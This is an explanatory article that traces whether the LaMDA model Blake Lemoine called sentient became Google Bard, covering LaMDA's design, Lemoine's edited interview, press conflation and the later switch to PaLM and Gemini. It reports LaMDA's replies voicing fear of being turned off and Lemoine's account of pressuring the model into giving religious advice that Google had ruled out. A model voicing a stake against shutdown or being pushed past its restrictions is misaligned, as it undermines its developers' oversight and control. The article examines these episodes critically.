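# Did the "sentient" LaMDA that Blake Lemoine described become Google Bard?

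## LaMDA and Blake Lemoine's claim, 2021–2022

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, said publicly that LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), a conversational AI system inside the company, was sentient, meaning that it could feel. On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot for the general public that ran on what the company called a lightweight version of LaMDA. Many news reports said this was the AI Lemoine had called sentient.

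"The same AI" can mean several things here, because Google used the name LaMDA for a whole family of models and Lemoine used it for something larger than any of them. A link to Bard is plausible at first sight, since the company and the LaMDA name are the same and Bard was announced only eight months after Lemoine's claim became public. Google had also been open about wanting LaMDA in its products. In the Washington Post story that first reported Lemoine's claim, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, Tiku (2022) wrote that chief executive Sundar Pichai had introduced LaMDA in 2021 with a plan to embed it in everything from Search to Google Assistant.

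### The models in Google's paper

A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write replies. It stores what it learns as numbers called parameters, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on selected examples or ratings. This changes how the model behaves, sometimes a great deal.

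*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), written by the Google researchers who built the system, is the fullest public description of it. The researchers trained models of three sizes, with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters. The training text ran to 1.56 trillion words, half of it dialogue from public forums. Training the largest model took almost 58 days on 1,024 of Google's specialised chips, and training the smallest took a day and a half on 64 chips.

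The researchers then fine-tuned LaMDA for quality (replies that were sensible, specific to the conversation and interesting), safety (replies that followed a list of rules against harmful or biased answers) and groundedness (factual claims that authoritative sources could support). Crowdworkers held thousands of conversations with LaMDA, and other crowdworkers rated the replies. The researchers used these ratings to train the model to predict ratings for its own replies. In use, it generated several candidate replies, dropped those with predicted safety ratings below a threshold and ranked the rest, with sensibleness counting three times as much as specificity or interestingness.

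LaMDA could also use outside tools: an information retrieval system, a calculator and a translator. In one example, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and the model's first draft included the claim that she had inspired Miró, which is very unlikely given their dates. The model then searched the retrieval system, found no support for the claim, and replaced it with a sourced remark about her practice of Japanese flower arrangement. The user would normally see only the final version.

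Model size and fine-tuning both affected the results, but not on the same measures. The figures below are the percentages of replies that human raters approved on each measure. The groundedness figures are based only on replies with factual claims.

| Model | Sensible | Interesting | Safe | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, fine-tuned | 81.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 | 53.0 |
| 8 billion, fine-tuned | 88.0 | 22.2 | 93.5 | 64.6 |
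| 137 billion, fine-tuned | 92.3 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 |
| 137 billion, before fine-tuning | 80.2 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 |

The smallest fine-tuned model was slightly more sensible than the largest model without fine-tuning, which had roughly seventy times as many parameters. The three fine-tuned sizes scored similarly on safety and interestingness, but their groundedness scores were twenty points apart. So two LaMDA models built by the same method from the same data could still differ noticeably in what they got right.

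Thoppilan and colleagues did not consider any of these finished. They called their work "just a recipe for generating 'LaMDAs'" that Google might eventually use to make versions for particular products. Google announced a second generation, LaMDA 2, on 11 May 2022.

### Lemoine's tests and the "interview"

Lemoine had worked at Google since 2015 and belonged to its Responsible AI organisation. In the autumn of 2021 he began talking to LaMDA as part of his job, having signed up to check it for discriminatory or hateful language. He described his method in Mind Matters News' *A Chat with Blake Lemoine on Google and AI Sentience*, a podcast posted in March 2023. He had LaMDA finish a story about a man applying for a bank loan, then changed the man's age or ethnicity and compared the endings. He also had it play a religious officiant in different places, to see whether its answers reflected local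 religions or the heavily Christian text of the internet. When he asked about Israel, which was a trick question, LaMDA chose the Jedi Order.

Lemoine was drawn in by his conversations with LaMDA about religion. He noticed that it produced statements about its own rights and personhood, and he decided to press further. "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he recalled in NPR's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'...* (2022).

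In April 2022, Lemoine shared a document titled *Is LaMDA Sentient?* with Google executives, written with a collaborator whose name he withheld. Most of it is what he called an interview, in which LaMDA's replies include claims to be a person, to feel joy and loneliness, and to fear being turned off. According to the document's notes on method, the interview combines nine separate chats, four held by Lemoine on 28 March 2022 and five by his collaborator on 30 March. They cut for length, changed the order of some exchanges and rewrote some of their own questions, marking those as edited. They left LaMDA's wording unchanged but sometimes joined several replies into one where they had prompted it to "continue".

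In the shorter introduction to the public version, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) wrote that the interview came from several chat sessions and that he had edited prompts but never responses. He did not mention the reordering or the joined replies there. The internal document linked to the raw transcripts, so colleagues could check the editing, but most people who later read the interview could not.

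Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into the claims and dismissed them. Lemoine then talked to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google, and reportedly invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA. He disputed this account of the lawyer's role in TechTarget's *Ex-Google engineer Blake Lemoine discusses sentient AI*, saying that he had only invited the lawyer to his house and that LaMDA had retained him. Google placed Lemoine on paid leave on Monday 6 June for breaking its confidentiality policy, and the Washington Post published its story on Saturday 11 June. Some reports reversed that order, including Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022), which said the leave followed his decision to go public. Google dismissed him on 22 July.

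### Google's reply

Google's position hardly changed over the summer. Its spokesperson Brian Gabriel told Tiku that a team of ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and informed him "that the evidence does not support his claims". In a statement reported by NPR, the company added that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and nobody else had concluded it was alive. Google said it dismissed Lemoine for persistently violating its employment and data security policies, and called his claims "wholly unfounded". Asked about the affair on stage in September, Pichai answered, "LaMDA is not sentient by any stretch of the imagination" (Robison, 2022, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says 'broken' Google Voice assistant...*). These statements address whether LaMDA was sentient, but they don't identify which LaMDA system Lemoine had been using.

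Fortune's *Google AI researchers sentient chatbot claims ridiculed by experts* (2022) gathered reactions from outside experts and found that most agreed with Google about sentience. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the effect to seeing a face in the moon. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, read a shortened version of the April document and saw a computer program producing text. Lemoine's position was less definite than the headlines suggested. He told TechTarget that sentience was a "working hypothesis", that the word had no scientific definition, and that he wanted Google to study LaMDA with the methods of psychology. His critics could answer that the interview was poor evidence even for a hypothesis, because early on he suggested to LaMDA that it would like more people to know it was sentient, and it agreed.

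### What "LaMDA" referred to

In 2022, most AI researchers took "LaMDA" to mean the trained model in the paper, a fine-tuned language model with a few tools attached. Many of the experts who rejected Lemoine's claim were thinking of something like this.

Lemoine thought his critics were arguing about the wrong object. In April he described LaMDA as "a complex dynamic system which generates personas", and by 20 June he was telling critics that it contained a language model and a whole set of other elements. The novelist Peter Watts (2022), in *The Jovian Duck*, thought this argument was fair but rejected the conclusion about sentience. After his dismissal, Lemoine told TechTarget that Meena, an earlier Google chatbot, was one of LaMDA's components, and that LaMDA had remembered him from one conversation to the next. He told Mind Matters News that LaMDA combined Google's web indexing, its analysis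 of YouTube videos and its route-finding for Maps, with a language model as the front end. He also said that LaMDA's training never stopped and that turning it off would mean powering down all of Google.

It is hard to establish from outside how much of Lemoine's account is right. The paper supports part of it, because LaMDA sent queries to a retrieval system and could draw on the open web, so it was more than just a text predictor. But the paper describes no connection to Maps or to YouTube's video analysis, though a version of LaMDA that recommended music did give links to YouTube. The training it describes takes place in stages before anyone uses the model. The discussion under *Lamda is not an LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, centered on this discrepancy between Lemoine's account and the paper. The post repeated a version of his account in which AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing program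 from Google's sister company DeepMind, retrained LaMDA in real time. An unnamed commenter who claimed to work with LaMDA replied that Lemoine was "not accurate here" and that the published work directly refuted him. Nobody can verify who the commenter was, but the paper does not mention AlphaStar.

Lemoine's firsthand evidence is also thin. Speaking to NPR about what happened inside LaMDA when it claimed to meditate, he said he had "never had access to those parts of the system". The paper is therefore the better guide to how LaMDA worked, at least as of January 2022. Google may have connected more to an internal version by the spring, and Lemoine worked there when he formed his view, but no one at Google has publicly confirmed the system he described.

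A chatbot also has a persona, the character it presents in one conversation. Thoppilan and colleagues created one with just one greeting, in which LaMDA introduced itself as Mount Everest, and raters judged 91% of its messages to be in keeping with the role. LaMDA occasionally slipped and referred to the mountain in the third person. The researchers attributed this to the training data, which mostly consists of people talking as people.

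Lemoine's interview also opens with a greeting. LaMDA introduces itself as a knowledgeable and friendly language model. Max Read made the comparison in *Is LaMDA Mount Everest* and argued that Lemoine had been talking to a role LaMDA was playing. Tiku saw the character change. When she asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no, it was "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine told her that she had never treated it like a person, and the conversation became fluid once she phrased her messages as he advised.

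In the April document, Lemoine wrote that some properties of the personas varied between conversations while others seemed fairly stable, and he asked whether the question of sentience should be asked about each persona or about the system that generated them. This problem is hard to see in the published interview because it presents nine conversations as if they were all with one speaker.

### Which version he used

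The chat screen that Lemoine showed Tiku listed several LaMDA models, including two called Cat and Dino. Gabriel described these as internal research demos. For the interview, Lemoine and his collaborator chose a persona labeled "OG LaMDA". According to the methods notes in Lemoine's document, the interface obscured which specific models were behind that label at the time. The notes refer anyone who wants to know to a named colleague, but no answer has become public.

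Only Lemoine has publicly identified the version, and he did so later. When the host of the Mind Matters News podcast brought up LaMDA 2 as a newer system, Lemoine told him that it was the one in the interview. He may well be right, since the chats took place about six weeks before Google announced LaMDA 2, and employees often use a model before the public hears of it. However, "OG" is slang for "original", an odd label for a second generation unless it described the persona rather than the underlying model. Google does not appear to have confirmed or denied his answer.

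No public source seems to give the size of the LaMDA model Lemoine interviewed. The closest is his remark to LaMDA during the interview that its neural network had "many billions of weights" (parameters), though he added that his numbers were guesses. That would fit the 137-billion-parameter model and, less well, the 8-billion-parameter one.

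## The launch of Bard and how reporters linked it to Lemoine, February–March 2023

Google let some of the public talk to LaMDA more than five months before it announced Bard. In May 2022, it presented LaMDA 2 and AI Test Kitchen, a phone app for trying out experimental AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022), the company began admitting small groups of users in the United States on 25 August, a month after it dismissed Lemoine. It extended access to New Zealand in October.

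The app allowed only three kinds of conversation. In the first, the user named a place and LaMDA suggested ways to explore it, and in the second, LaMDA broke a goal into smaller tasks. The third was a chat about dogs, which tested whether LaMDA could stay on the subject when the user tried to change it. In its post for New Zealand users, Google (2022) wrote that it had hired specialists to attack the model and look for harmful replies, and had added filters for sexual, hateful and illegal content. The demos ran on the "latest version of LaMDA, which has undergone key safety improvements". 9to5Google's *Google opens AI Test Kitchen waitlist registration as gradual US rollout starts* (2022) had already quoted this description in August. So the LaMDA in the app had probably changed since Lemoine's interview in March.

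Reporters linked Google's public tests of LaMDA to Lemoine's claim. Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* (2022) and, a day later, Washington Examiner's *Google to host public tests of AI that engineer alleged was sentient* (2022) did so in their headlines. Android Police (2022) suggested that readers curious about what had led Lemoine to his claim could sign up and talk to LaMDA themselves. Those who signed up got three demos, and could not have held a conversation like his about souls and the fear of being turned off.

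### What Google released

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity pushed Google to bring out a rival chatbot. Google employees were soon testing one with the working name Apprentice Bard. On 1 February 2023, before Google publicly announced Bard, eMarketer's *Google aims to beat OpenAI with chat and search bot features* described Apprentice Bard as based on LaMDA, "which a former company engineer thought was sentient", a reference to Lemoine.

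That announcement came on 6 February from Google's chief executive. Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, introduced Bard as an experimental service "powered by LaMDA" and opened it to what he called trusted testers. A Google spokesperson told the reporters of Bloomberg News' *Google releases ChatGPT rival AI 'Bard' to early testers* (2023) that these were people outside the company in a range of countries and regions. Pichai then explained which LaMDA they would be using:

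- Google was releasing Bard "initially with our lightweight model version of LaMDA".
- This "much smaller model" needed significantly less computing power, so Google could serve more users and collect more feedback.

He gave no parameter count or version number and did not mention Lemoine. He promised to hold Bard's replies to a high standard of "quality, safety and groundedness", the three goals the LaMDA researchers set in their 2022 paper. Bard clearly came out of the same research programme. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business, traced Bard to the work of Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of the LaMDA paper's authors.

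In the same report, current and former employees told the Journal that several controversies, including Lemoine's public dismissal, had left executives wary of showing AI products to the public. If they were right, the affair helped make Google slower to release something like Bard, regardless of which model Lemoine had used.

On 21 March Google opened a waitlist for Bard to users in the United States and the United Kingdom. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023), who ran product and research for Bard, wrote that it used "a lightweight and optimized version of LaMDA" and that Google would move it to newer, more capable models over time. They did not explain "optimized", which in this field usually means making a model faster or cheaper to run.

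Google would not share much about how Bard worked, but it told MIT Technology Review that Bard was built on a new version of LaMDA, according to the magazine's launch report, *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* (2023), which SecurityInfoWatch reprinted under license. Google had also fine-tuned Bard with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's replies and developers use the judgments to adjust its parameters so that it writes more of what people preferred. The LaMDA researchers had fine-tuned on human ratings too, but without reinforcement learning. So Bard's model had probably gone through at least one stage of training that the models in the 2022 paper had not. It is unclear whether the February testers were already using this new version.

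Bard also had limits separate from its underlying model. Users could exchange only a handful of messages with it in a session, because language models are more likely to go wrong in long conversations. Bard offered three drafts of each reply and refused some requests, including those for medical information. Even if Bard had run on the exact model Lemoine used, members of the public would have struggled to hold the kind of long, probing conversation that persuaded him that it was sentient.

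Accounts of Bard's access to the web conflict. Pichai wrote in February that it "draws on information from the web", but MIT Technology Review reported in March that Bard did not look up search results and that the model generated everything it returned. Hsiao and Collins called Bard "a direct interface to an LLM" (large language model) and pointed users to a separate button for checking replies in Google Search. The March descriptions are more specific and concern the version that the public could use. If they are right, Bard opened to the public without the retrieval system that LaMDA had used in the paper to check its facts. Hsiao and Collins's launch post included an example in which Bard got a houseplant's scientific name wrong.

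### How much smaller the model was

Neither announcement gives the size of Bard's first model, so any figure is an estimate. The most specific comes from Alan Thompson, an independent writer who tracks language models. In *Google Bard*, Thompson (2023) put the model at 2 billion parameters, "probably not 8B, and not 137B". The 2022 paper describes LaMDA models of these three sizes, so he was in effect choosing among the ones outsiders knew about. He quoted Pichai's remark about a much smaller model but gave no other argument for preferring 2 billion to 8 billion.

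Thompson estimated that Bard's model had 2 billion parameters, about one sixty-eighth of the 137 billion in the largest LaMDA in the paper. If it had 8 billion, like the middle model, the fraction would be about one seventeenth. The computing needed to write each word grows roughly in line with the number of parameters, so Google could have served around 68 users with the smallest model, or 17 with the middle one, using the computing needed to serve one user with the largest. Either figure fits what Pichai said about reaching more people.

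These fractions may be wrong for two reasons. Google may have trained a LaMDA of some other size for Bard, especially if the model was new. The fractions are also relative to the largest model in the paper, which may not be the one Lemoine used. If he used an 8-billion-parameter LaMDA, Bard's model could have been a quarter of the size of his, or the same size.

Thompson also quoted a Business Insider report of 14 March 2023 about a second chatbot inside Google, which employees called Big Bard. It too used LaMDA, but "with seemingly larger parameters that make it appear more intelligent". Thompson guessed that this was the 137-billion-parameter model, though his guess is no firmer than his other estimate. The report suggests that by March Google had LaMDA chatbots of at least two sizes under the Bard name and had released the smaller one to the public.

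The researchers trained each size of LaMDA separately, so each learned its own parameters. The 2-billion-parameter model in the paper had 10 layers, the successive stages of calculation that text passes through, while the largest had 64. If Google made Bard's model the same way, that model shared the larger models' general design and probably much of their training text, but none of their learned parameters.

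### What the launch reports said

Many reporters covering the February announcement briefly mentioned Lemoine. Some accurately wrote that Bard was built on the technology he had made famous, but others wrote that it was the same system he had tested, which nobody had established.

Tiernan Ray of ZDNET worded the connection most carefully. In his report, which also appeared as Hi-Network's *Google's Bard builds on controversial LaMDA bot that engineer called 'sentient'* (2023), he wrote that Bard "is based on LaMDA" and described Lemoine's claim separately. He also noted that Pichai had not mentioned the claim. But Ray did not say that Bard used a smaller version of LaMDA, and he ended by wondering whether sentience would become a distinguishing factor for Bard or ChatGPT. A reader could easily have concluded that whatever Lemoine saw in LaMDA might also appear in Bard.

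Bloomberg and Fortune each linked Bard to the sentience controversy in one sentence. Bloomberg reported that Bard would run on LaMDA, a model that "stirred controversy in May" when an engineer called it sentient (he went public in June). Fortune's *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) described Bard as powered by the language model that had caused debate "when an engineer referred to it as 'sentient'". Both sentences are true if LaMDA means the whole family of models. But neither outlet mentioned that Google was using a smaller version, so the natural reading is that Bard was the same program Lemoine had used.

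DW's *Google to introduce AI chatbot service* (2023) had much the same sentence about Lemoine and added that Google had dismissed his claim. Further down, it reported that Bard relied on a version of LaMDA that needed less computing power, which gave readers reason to doubt that the two systems were the same.

Gizmodo and Popular Science went further. Gizmodo's *Meet Bard, Google’s Answer to ChatGPT* described LaMDA as "the same AI engine" that a former engineer at the company had called sentient. This can be defended on the grounds that "engine" can refer to a design, since two cars can have the same engine without sharing any parts. Gizmodo also reported the lightweight version twice, in the subheading and in the next sentence. Popular Science's *Google’s own upcoming AI chatbot draws from the power of its search* is harder to defend. After naming LaMDA, its writer added in parentheses,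 "That's the AI model that one Google engineer tried to claim was sentient". He mentioned the lightweight version two paragraphs later, without asking whether it was the model Lemoine had talked to. He also wrote that Google's AI tools had not been available to the public before, overlooking AI Test Kitchen.

Leaving out the smaller model and overstating the link were separate faults. Gizmodo and Popular Science made the strongest claims that Bard was the LaMDA Lemoine had described, yet both mentioned the smaller model. Ray worded the link most accurately but left the smaller model out.

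AI Business' *Google Unveils Bard* described Lemoine's part accurately but misread what Pichai wrote about the model. Pichai had called the LaMDA model lightweight, but AI Business reported a "lightweight" version of Bard, smaller than a "main version of Bard" that Google had not yet released. Pichai's post doesn't mention a main version. Later news showed that a larger version, Big Bard, existed inside Google by March, but AI Business had no evidence for one in its February report.

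*Google's Bard vs ChatGPT*, a blog post from the privacy software company CyberGhost, contains the plainest error. It states that "previous conversations with Bard" had led Lemoine to his claim. That can't be right, because Lemoine recorded his interview in March 2022 and lost his job that July, and according to MIT Technology Review, Google had been working on Bard for only "a few months" when it opened to the public in March 2023. A company blog is weak evidence of what journalists believed, but it does show how retelling could distort the story.

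### How the two became one

Most of the confusion comes from the name "LaMDA", which refers to a family of models rather than a single program. Lemoine talked to LaMDA and Bard ran on LaMDA, but these may have been different members of the family, so the shared name doesn't show that Bard ran on what Lemoine had talked to.

Technology reporters had been writing about LaMDA as a single program since before Bard. ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing*, a report on AI Test Kitchen, called LaMDA "a 137-billion parameter large language model", though only the largest LaMDA model was that size. BigDATAwire (2023) shows how this affected coverage of Bard's launch. In one paragraph it reported that Bard would use a lightweight LaMDA, gave LaMDA's size as 137 billion parameters, and said that a second version from May 2022 sounded so human that an engineer had called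 LaMDA sentient. Each point has some basis, but the paragraph uses the name LaMDA for a lightweight model, a very large one and a supposedly sentient one, so readers cannot tell how they are related.

*LaMDA Comes Alive?*, which the online education company DeepLearning.AI published while Lemoine was on leave, had already given a better description of LaMDA as a family of models ranging from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters. A reporter who knew this could have seen that "a lightweight version" might be a different model from Lemoine's.

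Pichai's post made the mistake easier to make. He wrote near the top that Bard was "powered by LaMDA" and repeated it later, but he mentioned the lightweight model only after describing what Bard could do. He did not explain that LaMDA came in several sizes. Reporters also had to explain an unfamiliar name to general readers in a few words, and a clause about Lemoine was the obvious way to do it because he was the one thing about LaMDA that many of those readers would remember.

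AI Business and CyberGhost erred for a different reason. They treated the chatbot and its model as one thing. Bard was a product that combined a model with message limits, drafts and rules about what it would discuss, and Google said in March that it intended to replace the model. "Lightweight" described the model, but AI Business applied it to the product. CyberGhost applied Lemoine's claim about one LaMDA model, or about the larger system he believed he was talking to, to a product that did not yet exist when he made the claim.

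## What Lemoine and Google said about the link, and how LaMDA was replaced

Lemoine commented on Bard at least twice in 2023 and did not call it the system he had believed to be sentient either time. In February he described it as a different kind of system with the same engine, and in April as a simplified version of something Google had not released. Google's chief executive discussed Bard's model and Lemoine's claim separately in the same interview. By then the company was already replacing LaMDA, which ran Bard for about three months.

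### What Lemoine said about Bard

On 27 February 2023, three weeks after Google announced Bard, Newsweek published an essay by Lemoine. Subrealism's blog post *Why Do You Suppose Blake Lemoine Decided Google LaMDA Is Sentient?* (2023) reproduces the passage about Bard. Lemoine called LaMDA an engine for creating dialogue applications and wrote that he had tested it "through a chatbot we created". In his view, Bard, the newest product Google had built on LaMDA, was "a completely different kind of system" run by the same engine, rather than a chatbot.

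This does not confirm that Bard was his LaMDA, because Lemoine was using "engine" for something that could run many products, and he did not discuss which version of it ran Bard. He also wrongly called Bard an alternative to Google Search. Pichai had introduced it as a "conversational AI service", and a few days after the essay, Mollman (2023), in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, reported that the head of Bard had told staff it was "not search". Pichai's announcement had also promised new AI features for Search, and Lemoine may have confused these with Bard.

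He had not tried Bard either. Bove (2023), in *The fired Google engineer who thought its A.I. could be sentient*, reported that Lemoine admitted in the essay that he had yet to run experiments on the new chatbots. From what he had seen online, he thought Microsoft's Bing might be sentient, and Bing ran on technology from OpenAI, not on LaMDA. So Lemoine didn't think a chatbot had to come from LaMDA to be sentient, and even if he had thought Bard might be sentient too, that would not have made it the system he tested.

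Lemoine's evidence also depended on how Google had set up that system. He wrote in the essay that Google had instructed the AI to avoid certain topics, and that when those topics came up, its replies included statements that it felt anxious. He then tested whether it also behaved anxiously and concluded that it did. By making it insecure enough, he got it to tell him which religion to convert to, although Google had decided that it should not give religious advice. Google worked on restrictions like these before it released Bard, so the same trick might have failed on Bard even if the underlying model had been identical.

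A month later, on the Mind Matters News podcast, the host Robert Marks asked what would happen if someone copied LaMDA 2 onto another computer. Lemoine answered that there would be two separate sentient entities, like identical twins, who would be very similar at first and slowly drift apart. He did not apply this to Bard, but his answer implies that if Google had put an exact copy of his LaMDA into Bard, he would have counted the copy as a second individual. By the same analogy, a smaller model with its own parameters would be a more distant relative than a twin.

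Futurism published a long interview with Lemoine on 28 April, five weeks after Bard opened to the public. He now talked about Bard as something people held conversations with. He said that the most sophisticated system he had used at Google was "heavily multimodal", meaning it handled images and sounds as well as text, and that it had access to Google Books and essentially every other Google service. This was the system he had thought was "awake". "And they haven't let the public play with that one yet," he said, adding that Bard was "kind of a simplified version of that" and still had much of its liveliness.

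If Lemoine was right, the public had used something related to the AI that most impressed him, but not that AI itself. It is hard to tell how closely the two were related, because he did not explain what he meant by a "simplified version." It could be a smaller model trained in a similar way, or the same model with fewer services attached.

### How well his account holds up

Lemoine's February and April statements conflict less than they seem to, because he was comparing kinds of product in February and abilities in April. Both statements allow for shared technology, but neither implies that Bard was the same system he had tested. He does seem to have dropped the idea that Bard was not a chatbot, which trying Bard would have disproved.

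The multimodal system is harder to reconcile with what Google published. The LaMDA in the company's 2022 paper worked only with text. Lemoine's famous interview was also in text, and he told Mind Matters News that it was with LaMDA 2. He did not name the multimodal system in the Futurism interview. It may have been LaMDA 2, in a form that Google never described publicly, which would fit his claim on the podcast that LaMDA joined all of Google's AI together. If it was something else, the interview that made him famous was not with the AI he found most convincing.

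Bard lacked most of what Lemoine described. When Google opened it to the public in March, Hsiao and Collins said they still planned to add "multimodal experiences," among other things.

Lemoine told the editor Greg Ruggiero that summer, in the interview *How Do We Meet the AI Moment?* (2023), that he had found no sign of a mind in Meena, Google's earlier chatbot. Then, he said, Google added "a few more components", and these somehow produced a "spark of identity" in LaMDA. Hsiao and Collins had described Bard as a direct interface to a language model, which suggests it ran without those components. If Lemoine was right about the cause, Bard might therefore have lacked the spark. He doesn't seem to have reconciled this account with his remark in April that Bard had kept much of the other system's liveliness.

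He was also an outsider by then. Google put him on leave on 6 June 2022, eight months before it announced Bard, and dismissed him in July. He could compare Bard's replies with what he remembered, but he could not have seen how Google prepared the released model. The same limit applies to his statement to Futurism that nothing had come out in the previous twelve months that he hadn't already seen inside Google. He may well have seen earlier forms of these products, but he was gone for most of that period.

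Lemoine told Futurism that in mid-2021 Google was already working on something like Bard under another name and trying to find out whether it was safe to release. His bias testing was part of that effort, so he had reason to know. The Wall Street Journal also traced Bard to the work of two LaMDA researchers. MIT Technology Review reported that Google had been working on Bard for only a few months, but these accounts could all be true if Google restarted work on an older idea after ChatGPT appeared.

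The rest of the story is less certain. Lemoine said Google was about to release this product in the autumn of 2022 and then "deleted it", partly because of safety concerns he had raised. He could have learned of the plan before his leave began, but if Google cancelled it after that, he must have heard about the cancellation from someone else. Google offered the public AI Test Kitchen that autumn. When an interviewer asked Pichai in March 2023 whether safety was one reason Bard had not come out the year before, he answered, "It's tough to say."

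If Lemoine had the dates right, work on Bard's forerunner began months before he interviewed LaMDA in March 2022. Bard would have developed alongside the LaMDA he talked to, within the same research program. The idea that one later turned into the other would then be wrong about the order of events as well as the model.

Fortune's coverage of Lemoine that spring was unclear about both his role and his view of Bard. In March, Bove described LaMDA as a model Lemoine "helped create" and as the backbone of Bard. Lemoine described a smaller role to Futurism. He said he had been a beta tester for the lab since 2016, had advised it on using a bias-reduction algorithm he had invented, and had spent one quarter checking LaMDA's replies for bias, but was "never directly on the team that built it". The team used findings like his to retrain the model, so "helped create" has some basis, but the phrase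 makes him sound like one of LaMDA's developers, who would have known which parts of it went into Bard.

The April article has the opposite fault from most of the launch reports. Mollman (2023), in *A.I. needs ‘a new space in our world,’ says fired Google engineer*, quoted Lemoine's description of the multimodal system up to the point where he said that the public had not been allowed to use it, but left out his next sentence, which called Bard a simplified version. Fortune's readers learned, correctly, that the AI he had called awake was not the one Google had released, but not that he saw the two as related. Still, this was a smaller distortion than telling readers that Bard was the same AI.

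### What Google said

Neither of Google's two launch posts mentions Lemoine. Pichai came closest to connecting him with Bard in an interview for the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT*, published on 31 March 2023. When the hosts began by asking about Bard's lukewarm reception, Pichai reminded them that it ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA. "We put out one of our smaller models out there," he said, and compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars. He said Google had more capable models and was deliberately not connecting Bard to the most capable ones yet.

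Much later in the conversation, the host Casey Newton brought up the engineer who had believed that "LaMDA, this precursor to Bard, was sentient", and asked whether Pichai worried about such beliefs spreading. Pichai said yes, and that "you will see more like this" as models improved. He did not dispute the word "precursor", but that shows little, because Newton had not asked him whether LaMDA and Bard were the same. The word is also fairly accurate, since a precursor comes before something and need not be identical to it.

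Pichai said that about two years earlier, he and his son had talked at home to a version of LaMDA that Google had primed to play the planet Pluto. In a couple of the conversations, Pluto came across as very lonely because it was so far out in space. "I felt sad at that point talking to it," Pichai said, and he called the experience a little unsettling. He put his reaction down to anthropomorphizing, or seeing human qualities in other things. LaMDA's replies to Lemoine also mentioned loneliness. Pichai's story shows how easily an assigned role could bring out such replies, but not that every emotional reply came about that way.

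In April Pichai told the television program 60 Minutes that Google was holding back more advanced versions of Bard for testing. According to the transcript quoted by AIwire (2023), these versions could reason, plan and connect to internet search. This supports Lemoine's claim that Google had better systems than the public could use. It does not establish that any of them was the multimodal system he remembered, and Pichai did not suggest that they could feel.

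Google also warned users in its explainer on Bard that the chatbot's answers might suggest it had feelings. The company evidently expected some people to have conversations a little like Lemoine's, whatever model Bard was using.

None of these statements addresses whether Bard's model was the one Lemoine had tested, and Google does not appear to have answered that question publicly. Fortune asked Google for comment on Lemoine's statements in March 2023 and got no immediate reply. Google may not have thought the distinction worth making, since it had already denied that LaMDA was sentient.

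### From LaMDA to Gemini

Google soon replaced LaMDA in Bard, first with PaLM (Pathways Language Model), a more capable family of models, and then with Gemini.

| From | Model behind the chatbot |
|---|---|
| 6 February 2023 | Lightweight LaMDA, for testers |
| 21 March 2023 | Lightweight and "optimized" LaMDA, for the public |
| 31 March 2023 | Probably LaMDA with some improvements from PaLM |
| 10 May 2023 | PaLM 2 |
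| December 2023 | Gemini Pro |
| February 2024 | Gemini models, with the chatbot itself renamed Gemini |

It is unclear whether Google replaced LaMDA in Bard at the end of March. Pichai had told Hard Fork that Google would soon be "upgrading Bard to some of our more capable PaLM models", which sounds like a replacement. But Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, described a more limited change on Twitter on 31 March. He wrote that Google had improved Bard's math and logic by "incorporating some of the advances we've developed in PaLM", as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google updates Bard to improve math, logic responses*.

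Reporters understood this differently. Fortune (2023) wrote on 6 April that Google had upgraded Bard's underlying model from LaMDA to the larger PaLM. A few days later, Tom's Guide's *Google Bard launches ‘Experiment updates’* (2023) described Google as integrating PaLM with Bard's existing LaMDA model. Krawczyk's wording fits the Tom's Guide account better. On 10 May, at its annual developer conference, I/O, Google said that Bard was now "fully" running on PaLM 2, which also suggests that PaLM had not completely replaced LaMDA in March. Google did not explain what the partial change involved. It might have trained LaMDA further with methods or data from the PaLM project, or sent some questions to a PaLM model and the rest to LaMDA.

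The May change was clearer. Axios' *Google debuts latest AI model, updated chatbot, Pixel devices* (2023) reported that Google was using PaLM 2 in Search, its cloud business and Bard. Like LaMDA, PaLM 2 was a family of models, the smallest of which could run on a phone, so the name alone does not identify the exact model Bard used. But the change did end LaMDA's use in Bard. It came 93 days after the February announcement, and the general public had been able to sign up for only the last 50 of those days.

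Google has replaced the model several more times since the renaming, each time with a later generation of Gemini. The chatbot no longer runs on any version of LaMDA, including the one Lemoine described.

These dates matter to anyone using Bard's replies as evidence about LaMDA. People were already doing so in April 2023, with opposite results. On 5 April, members of a mailing list for futurists were arguing under the heading "Bard (i.e. LaMDA) admits it isn't sentient". The heading equates the product with the model family and presents a chatbot's reply as a confession. Google had started to bring PaLM into Bard by then, so even equating Bard with LaMDA was only partly right.

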